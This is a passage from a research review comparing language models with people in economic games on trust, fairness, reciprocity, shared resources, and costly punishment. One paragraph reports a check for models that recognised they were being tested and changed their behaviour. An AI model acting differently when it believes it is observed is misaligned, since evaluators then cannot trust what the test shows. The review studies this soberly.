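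Assigned personas affected the results more than the choice of chatbot did. With a selfish persona, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard all trusted and repaid less than people. With an unselfish persona or none, ChatGPT-4 showed more trust and reciprocity than people or the other two chatbots. In an earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 played 53 characters with names, genders and addresses, and sent a median of 70%. Ou and colleagues found much lower trust when ChatGPT-4 had no persona. An average for ChatGPT-4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

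A temporary mood can also change how much a model gives. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness in models before a dictator game with stakes of 5 to 15 dollars. Models that reasoned before answering gave more than they did in a neutral state, as people also do when sad. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other models.

### Agreeing on a fair rule

The games above measure how much a player gives up. A different kind of experiment asks groups which rule for sharing income is fair. In a study published in 1992, Frohlich and Oppenheimer put 34 groups of five students behind a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Each group discussed four principles and tried to agree unanimously on one:

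- maximise the income of the worst-off person
- maximise average income
- maximise average income, but guarantee everyone a minimum
- maximise average income, but limit the gap between rich and poor

The choice affected the students' pay, because a random draw then assigned each of them to an income class.

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with groups of agents. Their method requires researchers to list and justify every change they make when adapting a human experiment, and to test whether the important changes affect the result. Here, the changes included having agents speak in turns instead of conversing freely, replacing cash with a symbolic bank balance, and giving each agent a written memory of limited length. The main comparison used three Gemini 2.5 models. Further runs used other models or personas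 written in different languages.

| Groups | Guaranteed minimum | Worst-off first | No agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 1 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 agents | 29 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Agents using three Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 4 | 33 |
| Agents using three other US models | 21 | 4 | 6 | 33 |
| Agents with English personas | 30 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Agents with Mandarin personas | 27 | 1 | 6 | 34 |
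| Agents with Spanish personas | 17 | 0 | 15 | 34 |

The table omits the few groups that chose one of the other two principles. People and Gemini agents favoured the same rule, but the agents agreed on it more often. Individual agents also moved further towards the group's view during discussion than students did. With so few groups, the difference of six between students and Gemini agents is only modest evidence that agents are more uniform.

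The differences between sets of agents are larger. Nearly half of the groups using Chinese models put the worst-off first, a rule that only one student group chose. With Spanish personas, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree. Three models per country are too few to attribute the Chinese models' choices to national culture, and the experiment does not explain why so many groups with Spanish personas failed to agree. Still, a team that tested only English-speaking Gemini agents would have concluded that agents share the usual human view of fairness and hold it more firmly than people do.

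### When the stakes look real

Most dictator games do not resemble real decisions. For example, one prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) begins with "Standard allocation experiment" and requires a single whole number as the answer. A model might behave differently if the same game were set in a story about weapons or medicine.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 such stories, built from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 selected the risks that involved several parties, matched them to six two-player games, wrote a story for each match and graded the results. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development while a rival state makes the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which accelerating counts as defection,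 but the story uses no numbers or technical terms.

The model recommends an action to the minister. The same model separately reads the story from the rival's side and recommends an action for that side. Cobben and colleagues then check whether the two recommendations together give the largest total payoff. In the weapons story, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration.

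Across 15 models, the pair of recommendations reached the best joint outcome in 61% of stories. EuroSafeAI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a research group's web page, describes a version with 2,009 stories and a nearly identical rate of 62%. The rate depends heavily on the game:

| Game | What makes it difficult | Stories | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting always pays the individual more | 490 | 47% | 2% to 98% |
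| Chicken | Being aggressive pays unless both are, which is disastrous | 379 | 77% | 36% to 92% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation pays best, but only if both choose it | 317 | 57% | 20% to 85% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option without talking | 180 | 80% | 50% to 92% |
| Battle of the sexes | As above, but each prefers a different option | 141 | 47% | 23% to 68% |
| No conflict | Nothing, since one option is best for everyone | 28 | 100% | 96% to 100% |

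The 39% failure rate combines different kinds of failure. In battle of the sexes, two players who each tossed a coin would match half the time, so a score of 47% mainly reflects the difficulty of coordinating without communication. In the stag hunt, choosing the safe option may show doubt about the other player rather than selfishness. The prisoner's dilemma is the clearest test of whether a model gives up an advantage for a better joint result.

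Models differed widely on that test. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated in 98% of the stories, compared with 84% for Llama 3.3 70B, 59% for GPT-5.2, 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached 77%, so capability does not explain the ranking. Chance does not explain it either, because when Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on a sample of the stories, the overall scores varied by only about 1.6 percentage points.

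GT-HarmBench has no human players, so it cannot show that models cooperate less than people. Bin Tareaf cites individual cooperation rates of 20 to 50% from human studies of the prisoner's dilemma. The 47% counts only games in which both copies cooperated, so the models' average individual rate was at least 47%, near the top of the human range or above it. The comparison is rough because the people played for themselves and for modest sums, while the models advised a minister or a company.

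When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, both copies defected in 91% of games on average. Adding the payoffs to the full stories had a smaller effect, making the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less common across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. GPT-5 models were among those that changed most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. In these tests, most of the cooperation appeared only when a story supplied realistic stakes.

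One reason may be that the stories make the cooperative choice look like the ethical one. In one, two security chiefs discover that someone has altered a shared payment ledger. Reporting it to the regulator counts as cooperating, and hiding it counts as defecting. In another, two psychiatrists decide whether to explain a drug's risks honestly to patients. A model could cooperate in both stories by avoiding deception, without giving any weight to the other player's payoff. The written reasoning of four models fits this explanation but does not prove it. Concern for general welfare and safety was more common before good joint outcomes, and maximising one's own payoff was more common before bad ones.

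The models may have behaved this way because they recognised the test, but that explanation seems less likely. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, checked 2,666 records of reasoning and found signs in only 9 that a model had noticed the test and adjusted its behaviour. However, a model could do so without writing it down, and the judge saw only summaries of the reasoning for five of the ten models checked. The tested models date from late 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not describe models released in 2026.

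When different models played each other, the rate of best joint outcomes fell by 6 percentage points on average, mostly at the expense of the most cooperative models. In a further test with six models, Cobben and colleagues added either non-binding messages or binding agreements between players to the stories. Both raised the overall rate of good outcomes but made outcomes worse in chicken, where models often chose the aggressive option after being told that the other side would give way. Because both sides had received the same assurance, disastrous collisions rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with agreements.

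## Do models return cooperation and respond to defection over time?

When the same players meet repeatedly, they can return favours, retaliate, forgive or take turns. A model can look generous on average without doing any of these, so researchers track how its choices change after another player cooperates or defects.

### Forgiving a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five language models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, were already old when the study was published, so the results describe an earlier generation. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing.

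GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated. When another program defected only in the first round, GPT-4 cooperated in that round and defected in the remaining nine.

This earned GPT-4 90 points and its partner 10. If GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating in the second round, it would have earned 72 and its partner 82. Continuing to defect therefore gained GPT-4 18 points but reduced the pair's total by 54, and it was safe only because the program never retaliated. But against the program that always cooperated, GPT-4 earned 80 points when it could have earned 100 by defecting in every round, so it was not simply maximizing its own score.

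To check whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that its partner wanted to cooperate again, Akata and colleagues told it beforehand that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 responded by defecting in every round. It forgave only when the prompt supplied an excuse for the defector. When it was told that other players sometimes make mistakes, which also makes people more forgiving, it began cooperating again in round 3, as Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) reported in an earlier preprint. Changing the labels, the cover story or the currency made little difference in most versions.

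### Taking turns

In the study's version of the Battle of the Sexes, if both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different options, neither gets any points. People who play it repeatedly often end up alternating between the two options, which gives each of them 85 points over ten rounds.

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half of the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 available. Its inflexibility helped it in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this game it lowered both players' scores.

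GPT-4 had enough information to do better. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it got the alternation right from round 5. When it observed the same game instead of playing, it did so from round 3. Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own led it to alternate from round 5. Akata and colleagues call this technique *social chain-of-thought*, after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

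The technique also helped when GPT-4 played with people. In an online experiment, 195 participants played ten rounds of each game, some against ordinary GPT-4 and some against GPT-4 with the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, participants and GPT-4 chose the same option more often when GPT-4 used the prediction step, and participants scored more. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly but scores did not change. Participants were more likely to think the version with the prediction step was human.

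### Reciprocity in newer models

In a more recent study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso calculated how often each of 25 models cooperated directly after the other player had cooperated and directly after the other player had defected. The results cover ten cooperation games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

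| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The top four models clearly practise direct reciprocity. GPT-5 Nano hardly reacts to its partner, because it almost always defects. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after a defection. This matches no strategy Affonso knows of, and a partner could exploit it by defecting.

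Affonso describes the Claude models and GPT-4.1 as reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders that never forgive. The results don't support such a sharp division, since GPT-4.1 cooperated less often after a defection than Gemini 3 Pro did. The measure also covers only responses to the previous round. *Tit-for-tat*, which copies the partner's last move, defects after a defection but cooperates again as soon as the partner does, whereas a true grudge-holder never cooperates again. Telling them apart requires a partner that defects once and then cooperates, like the one Akata and colleagues used.

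Overall cooperation in Affonso's games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nine of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against programs with fixed strategies, playing each game once against each program. The other sixteen, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against each other. The overall rate of a model that reciprocates depends heavily on its opponents, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Differences in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, however, because it defected even when its partner had just cooperated.

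Cooperation could differ widely between older and newer versions of a model. Against the same set of opponents, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that switches its agent to a newer version therefore can't assume that the agent will treat partners as before.

The smaller open-weight models in SILICA also cooperated at very high or very low rates. When two copies of the same model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ten of the twelve models cooperated in at least 73% of rounds and the other two in 7% or less. None fell within the human range of 20 to 50%. A simple learning program, which tends to repeat choices that scored well before, cooperated in 42% of rounds. The high rates provide little evidence about reciprocity, because two copies that always cooperate never face a defection.

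### Contributions over ten rounds

In the public goods game, people's contributions usually decline over the rounds. Bin Tareaf compared this decline with the behaviour of eleven models that played in groups of four and could not punish each other. He also ran a program written to behave as a conditional cooperator.

| Players | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People (reference values) | 50% | 15% |
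| Conditional-cooperator program | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Phi-3 | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 99% |

Only Qwen3-32B's contributions declined, and they started so low that they hardly resembled people's. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the beginning. The simple program produced a human-like decline in SILICA's version of the game, so the rules do not prevent one.

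Teo found much the same in the Qwen 2.5 family. He tested 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training stage and prompt wording, with 24 groups of four in each. Contributions declined in only a few combinations, all of which used the same small model with a prompt that emphasised competition. The steepest decline was 0.63 tokens per round, compared with 0.91 for people. The study is a working draft from June 2026 and covers one family of models.

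Teo then compared what a model says it would do with what it does over ten rounds. As Fischbacher and colleagues had done with people, he asked how much a player would give for each possible average contribution by the others. For every extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, depending on the temperature, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model added only 0.12 to 0.23. Human conditional cooperators add between 0.5 and 0.7. The largest model answers the hypothetical question much as people do, but its contributions do not decline when it plays the game. Teo attributes this to models retrieving a fixed response to a type of game and not revising their expectations as the rounds go by.

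A simpler possible explanation for steady contributions is that the groups have no free-riders. If each player starts by giving 10 tokens, then gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the previous round, everyone gives 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 in every later round. These players are all conditional cooperators, yet their contributions never fall. Contributions in human groups decline because some people free-ride and others aim slightly below the average. In both SILICA and Teo's experiments, all four players ran on the same model, so a group of generous models had no committed free-rider to react to. Steady contributions in such a group are weak evidence that the model would keep giving if another player exploited it. Groups that mix different kinds of model, such as reasoning and non-reasoning ones, provide a harder test.

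The lack of a decline in cooperation is not a problem in itself. Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 ended close to the best possible result for the group, while people usually lose most of that benefit as their cooperation falls from round to round. The difference matters mainly to researchers who want models to stand in for people, and to anyone whose agents may meet a free-rider.

### The last round

Many people defect when they know a round is the last. Affonso cites cooperation rates of 10 to 20% in the final round of repeated prisoner's dilemmas of known length.

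Teo told his models when they had reached the last round, but the 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one, which Teo treats as noise. It did contribute between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the prompt said that the game would continue with a given probability after each round than when the prompt fixed the number of rounds. Smaller models responded to neither the last round nor this difference. In the study by Akata and colleagues, neither the last round nor the probability of another round changed GPT-4's choices.

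Only some of Affonso's models fit Teo's description of them as collapsing into defection in the last round, which he contrasts with his own result. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round 9, then fell to 0% in round 10, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in 56 to 57% of final rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 59%. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate was below 3% from the beginning, so it had little room to fall.

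Most of the apparent disagreement disappears when particular models are compared. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than those he tested. This could explain Gemini 3 Pro's behavior, but size alone can't explain the difference, because Claude Opus models are also far more capable than any Teo tested and they kept most of their cooperation. The games also differed, since Teo's players were in groups of four copies, while Affonso's largest models played against fixed programs, some of which defected from the start. The decline in Claude's cooperation from almost 100% in round 1 may therefore be ordinary retaliation. Gemini's sudden drop in cooperation between rounds 9 and 10 is much harder to attribute to its opponents.

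Affonso interprets the Gemini pattern as building a reputation and then exploiting it. In their written reasoning, the models often mention trust and reputation until round 9 and defection in round 10, which fits this interpretation. He suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, though he accepts that they may not be applying backward induction to these decisions. Defecting in the final round does not prove that a model is calculating, however. In SILICA, Qwen3-32B often defected in the last round even when cooperating had a higher payoff, which looks like a memorized pattern. A player who applied backward induction fully would defect from round 1, as GPT-5 Nano nearly did.

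### Managing a shared resource

In the public goods game, a group that contributes too little in one round can start afresh in the next, but an overfished fishery may not recover. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In one scenario, the resource is a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish double at the end of the month, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

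Half of the stock is the most that the group can take without leaving fewer fish for the next month. With a full lake, that is 10 tons each. Small excesses add up quickly:

| Month | Fish at the start | Catch if each agent wants 12 tons | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

An agent in this group catches 32 tons in total, but it would have caught 120 over the year at 10 tons a month. Even a selfish agent should therefore want the lake to survive, so GovSim is partly a test of foresight. The main difficulty is that no agent can protect the lake alone.

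Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic, one with sheep on a pasture and the other with factories beside a river. Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times per model and counted how often the resource lasted all twelve months.

| Model | Runs that survived | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
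| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates rise steeply from the weakest model to the strongest, so these rates may not apply to current systems. The simulation also has no human players for comparison.

Much of the failure seems to come from poor reasoning about the future. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable amount in at most 30% of cases. Models that did better on these questions also kept the resource alive longer in the simulation. More capable models may do better at both for other reasons, so this correlation does not prove that foresight was the cause.

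Agents did much better when one added sentence told them that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which the program recalculated each month. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units. The sentence was based on *universalisation*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so the improvement may come as much from not having to calculate that limit as from the moral question.

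Conversation helped too. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion stage for the four best models, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most conversations, agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. These agreements did not hold up very well against a selfish outsider. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that survived fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average gain per agent from 66 units to 35. In one of the runs that ended well, the newcomer harvested heavily at first but took less after talking with the others.

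### Judging someone who refuses to help

Direct reciprocity works only when the same players meet again. In larger communities, people also rely on reputation, so they need a way to judge refusals as well as a willingness to help. Suppose Ana, who is known to be helpful, refuses to help Ben, who is known to refuse everyone who asks him. The community must then decide whether Ana's refusal should harm her reputation.

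If Ana refuses to help Ben, who never helps anyone, a rule called *image scoring* lowers her reputation, because it counts every act of help as good and every refusal as bad. Ana then has a reason to help Ben just to protect her reputation, and Ben can keep taking help without giving any. A more discerning rule also considers whom she refused, and counts her refusal as justified. Theorists have identified eight such rules, known as the *leading eight*, that reliably sustain cooperation between pairs.

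Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this theory to groups in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*. In their main model, three players at a time play a public goods game, and observers then label each player good or bad. They showed mathematically that the most stable forms of cooperation share a principle, which they sum up as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if both partners have good reputations, but a player in good standing should not contribute if exactly one partner has a bad reputation. Withholding stops free-riders from spreading while they are still rare.

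If the pool doubles every contribution and divides the total equally among three players, withholding 1 point reduces the payoff of each of the other two players by two thirds of a point, so the partner with a good reputation loses as much as the free-rider.

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game across twelve situations, which varied the player's own reputation, the two partners' reputations and whether the player had contributed. Each model judged every situation 50 times, with the neutral letters X and Y in place of "cooperate" and "defect". When given only the rules and the reputations, both models approved of cooperation and condemned defection in almost every situation. Ana's refusal would count against her under this rule.

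The researchers then tried two more informative prompts. One described what the leading eight have in common, and the other explained that the aim was to find a norm that sustains cooperation and resists free-riding, and that defection can sometimes be acceptable. Both prompts made the models less likely to approve of helping players with bad reputations and more likely to approve of refusing to help them. The change was largest when both partners had bad reputations. When only one did, the models still approved of refusing help less than half the time.

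Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to protect cooperation from exploitation. The models approve of helping free-riders, but they also judge harshly anyone who refuses to help them. They tend not to withhold help when only one partner is bad, which is understandable because withholding it would also harm the innocent partner. Wei and colleagues say that the intuitive way to extend the two-player rules is to withhold help only when every partner is bad, and that their analysis was needed to show otherwise. Because the experiment compares the models with a mathematical ideal rather than with human judgements, it can't show that people would do better.

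Judging other players is also a different task from playing. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini 3 models nearly always stopped cooperating after a partner defected, but they were not the models Wei and colleagues tested, and they had their own payoffs at stake. An agent that runs a rating system or settles complaints would judge others, like Wei and colleagues' observers. If it penalised every refusal to cooperate, users would have a reason to keep dealing with known cheats.

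Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used the *donor game* to test whether agents would develop norms of indirect reciprocity, in which agents reward others who have a reputation for generosity. One agent can give up some of its resources so that another gains more than the donor loses. The two do not meet again, so the donor can benefit only if others later reward its generosity. The agents played over many generations, and newcomers inherited strategies from successful agents.

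Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored higher on average than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which in turn scored higher than GPT-4o groups. Separate runs of the same model also developed differently. A high score alone does not show that agents had learned to reward helpers, because a group whose members help everyone also scores well as long as no free-rider joins.

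## Do models pay to punish norm-breakers, and does their punishment work?

Refusing to contribute is a poor way to discourage a free-rider in a group, because it also hurts the other members. Costly punishment can target the free-rider alone, but someone has to give up part of their own payoff to impose it.

In the four-player public goods game, a lone free-rider ends the round with 44 points instead of the 32 it would have earned by contributing. Several tests of language models use a simpler punishment rule than the Zurich experiment did, in which each point spent removes 3 points from the target. Spending four points therefore cancels the free-rider's gain of 12, and spending five leaves it with 29, less than if it had contributed. Some designs remove more per point spent. In a task from Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a player can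 spend 6 points to remove 30 from a partner who refused to share.

If the three contributors pay 2, 2 and 1 of the five points, they end with 22, 22 and 23, while a contributor who left the punishing to the others would have kept 24. If the free-rider then contributes from the next round on, every contributor earns 32 a round instead of 24, including anyone who paid nothing. Even a contributor who paid all five points alone would recover them within one round. A selfish player can therefore gain by punishing if the group stays together, the free-rider responds and nobody else is willing to pay, but punishing in the last round only loses points.

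Punishment also shrinks the group's total earnings. Those five points remove 20, 5 from the punishers and 15 from the target, and the group gains nothing unless behaviour changes. If the same five points fall on a contributor, that player ends with 9 while the free-rider keeps 44, which gives the contributor a strong reason to stop contributing. We therefore learn little from a model's willingness to spend on punishment unless we also know whom it punishes and whether the group contributes more afterwards.

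### Groups that reward instead of punishing

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents a choice between rewarding and punishing. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The program multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend further tokens on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment removed 3.

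Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. Both totals include 20 tokens intended for sanctions. Agents saw their own last five rounds and an anonymous record of what everyone had done. They could not talk, and the program changed their labels every round, so no agent could build a personal reputation. The prompts mentioned no goal or norm.

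Deterring free-riding takes few tokens in this game. An agent that contributes nothing while the other six give everything gains about 15 tokens, and it would lose 18 if each of the six spent one token to punish it.

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, the reverse of what people did in the human comparison, an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 or less | Tokens earned per round |
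|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
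| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their tests between January and March 2025 and found four patterns over the 15 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini built up high contributions and kept them high. Agents running on o1-mini left the group with sanctions, and their contributions fell to zero. At low and medium reasoning, o3-mini contributed a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened. At high reasoning, o3-mini switched between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview, but each was run only once, while most models were run five times. When the researchers changed the game's parameters or told it as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected.

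Models can cooperate even if they rarely punish. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, matched the human contribution while punishing about once for every 17 rewards. The four most cooperative models also had hardly anyone to punish, because none of their agents ever contributed 5 tokens or less. Their low ratios of punishment to reward are therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a determined free-rider.

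Rewards have the advantage in this game that they only move tokens from one agent to another, whereas each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. But a reward encourages contributions only if free-riders don't receive it too, and offsetting the gain from free-riding takes about 15 tokens of extra rewards, compared with 6 tokens of punishment. A credible threat of punishment also uses no tokens while everyone complies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence or simply favour friendly exchanges, a preference that could make their cooperation less stable.

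The ratio also doesn't show how much punishment there was. Because rewards cancel out across agents, average earnings without any punishment should be 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. That gives 48.2 for GPT-4o, almost exactly what its agents earned, 48.9 for GPT-4o-mini, whose agents earned only 41.4, and 47.5 for o3-mini at high reasoning, whose agents earned 37.0. By this rough calculation, the single group of o3-mini agents lost so much to punishment that it would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. Even Llama-3.3-70B lost about 4 tokens per agent per round.

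Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. Agents in the cooperative groups were 63 percentage points more likely than those running on o1-mini to cite the benefits of cooperation. They were also 38 points more likely to mention influencing the game, for example by using sanctions. The o1-mini agents more often cited the selfish equilibrium or a wish to keep things simple. One reasoned that contributing nothing would earn it the most because its group had no way to enforce cooperation.

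### When the option to punish lowers contributions

People in Zurich contributed far more once they could punish. Bin Tareaf added a punishment stage to SILICA's public goods game, letting each of the four agents spend up to 10 points punishing each of the others. He could compare final-round contributions with and without punishment for nine models. For four of them, contributions were significantly lower with punishment, by as much as 53% of the endowment.

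Most models punished heavily. The median model bought punishment in 97% of its runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. If all four agents spend that much, they use up 10 points a round and destroy another 30. Full cooperation earns the group only 48 points more than if nobody contributed, so punishment on this scale would wipe out most of the gain.

The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between punishment spending and the change in contributions was −0.84, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf concludes that agents respond to being punished in the opposite way from people, but the correlation could also arise if agents punished more because contributions were already falling.

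The comparison with people is also imperfect, because punishment in Zurich reversed a decline in contributions, and most SILICA groups had no decline to reverse. Some models, such as Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, gave almost everything by the final round without any punishment, so punishment could lower their contributions much more than it could raise them.

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a related problem with an invented example. Suppose a rule change raises the share of players who believe cooperating benefits them from a quarter to three quarters. If people act on that belief, their cooperation rate rises by the same amount. A model that always cooperates would show no change in cooperation, even if its beliefs matched theirs.

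Zheng and colleagues also built a benchmark of 30 classic human experiments to compare what models predict with what groups of agents do. The best-performing model scored 0.847 at predicting the direction of an effect, but only 0.453 when agents had to produce the effect by interacting. Results were worse in experiments with longer chains of cause and effect. Punishment involves such a chain, because an agent has to notice the free-rider, pay to punish it and choose the right amount, and the free-rider then has to change its behaviour. A model could therefore correctly predict that punishment raises contributions even if punishment doesn't raise them among its own agents.

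Teo found no benefit from punishment either. He tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and charged agents 1 token to remove 3 from another agent. The human benchmark he gives is a gain of about 12 tokens in final-round contributions with punishment, but in his simulations contributions fell slightly at every model size.

| Parameters, in billions | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed, all rounds | Extra punishment per token contributed, round 1 |
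|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

To check whether a loaded word was discouraging the agents, Teo tested four of the model sizes with the same sanction under four names: "punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points". The harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, and he attributes the fall to the cost of the sanction instead. Contributions still varied with the name, but in no clear order. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the final round when the prompt used "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". The 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens when agents could charge a "fee", slightly more than it did without any sanction. The safest conclusion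 is that no wording produced anything like the gain seen in humans; the small falls in contributions are less certain.

### Whom models punish

The last two columns of the table show how punishment varied with the target's contribution. A positive number means agents who contributed more were punished more. The 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models followed this pattern, while the largest model punished low contributors more.

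Contributing a token costs an agent 0.6 tokens, and each punishment point costs its target 3, so punishment makes contributing worthwhile only if each extra token contributed spares the contributor at least 0.2 punishment points. If Teo's figures count punishment points, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's punishment added about 1.9 tokens to the cost of each token contributed, roughly three times the usual 0.6. With a figure of −0.25, the largest model targeted punishment just well enough to make contributing worthwhile, yet its contributions did not rise. At that size, the problem seems to lie more in how agents respond to punishment than in whom they punish.

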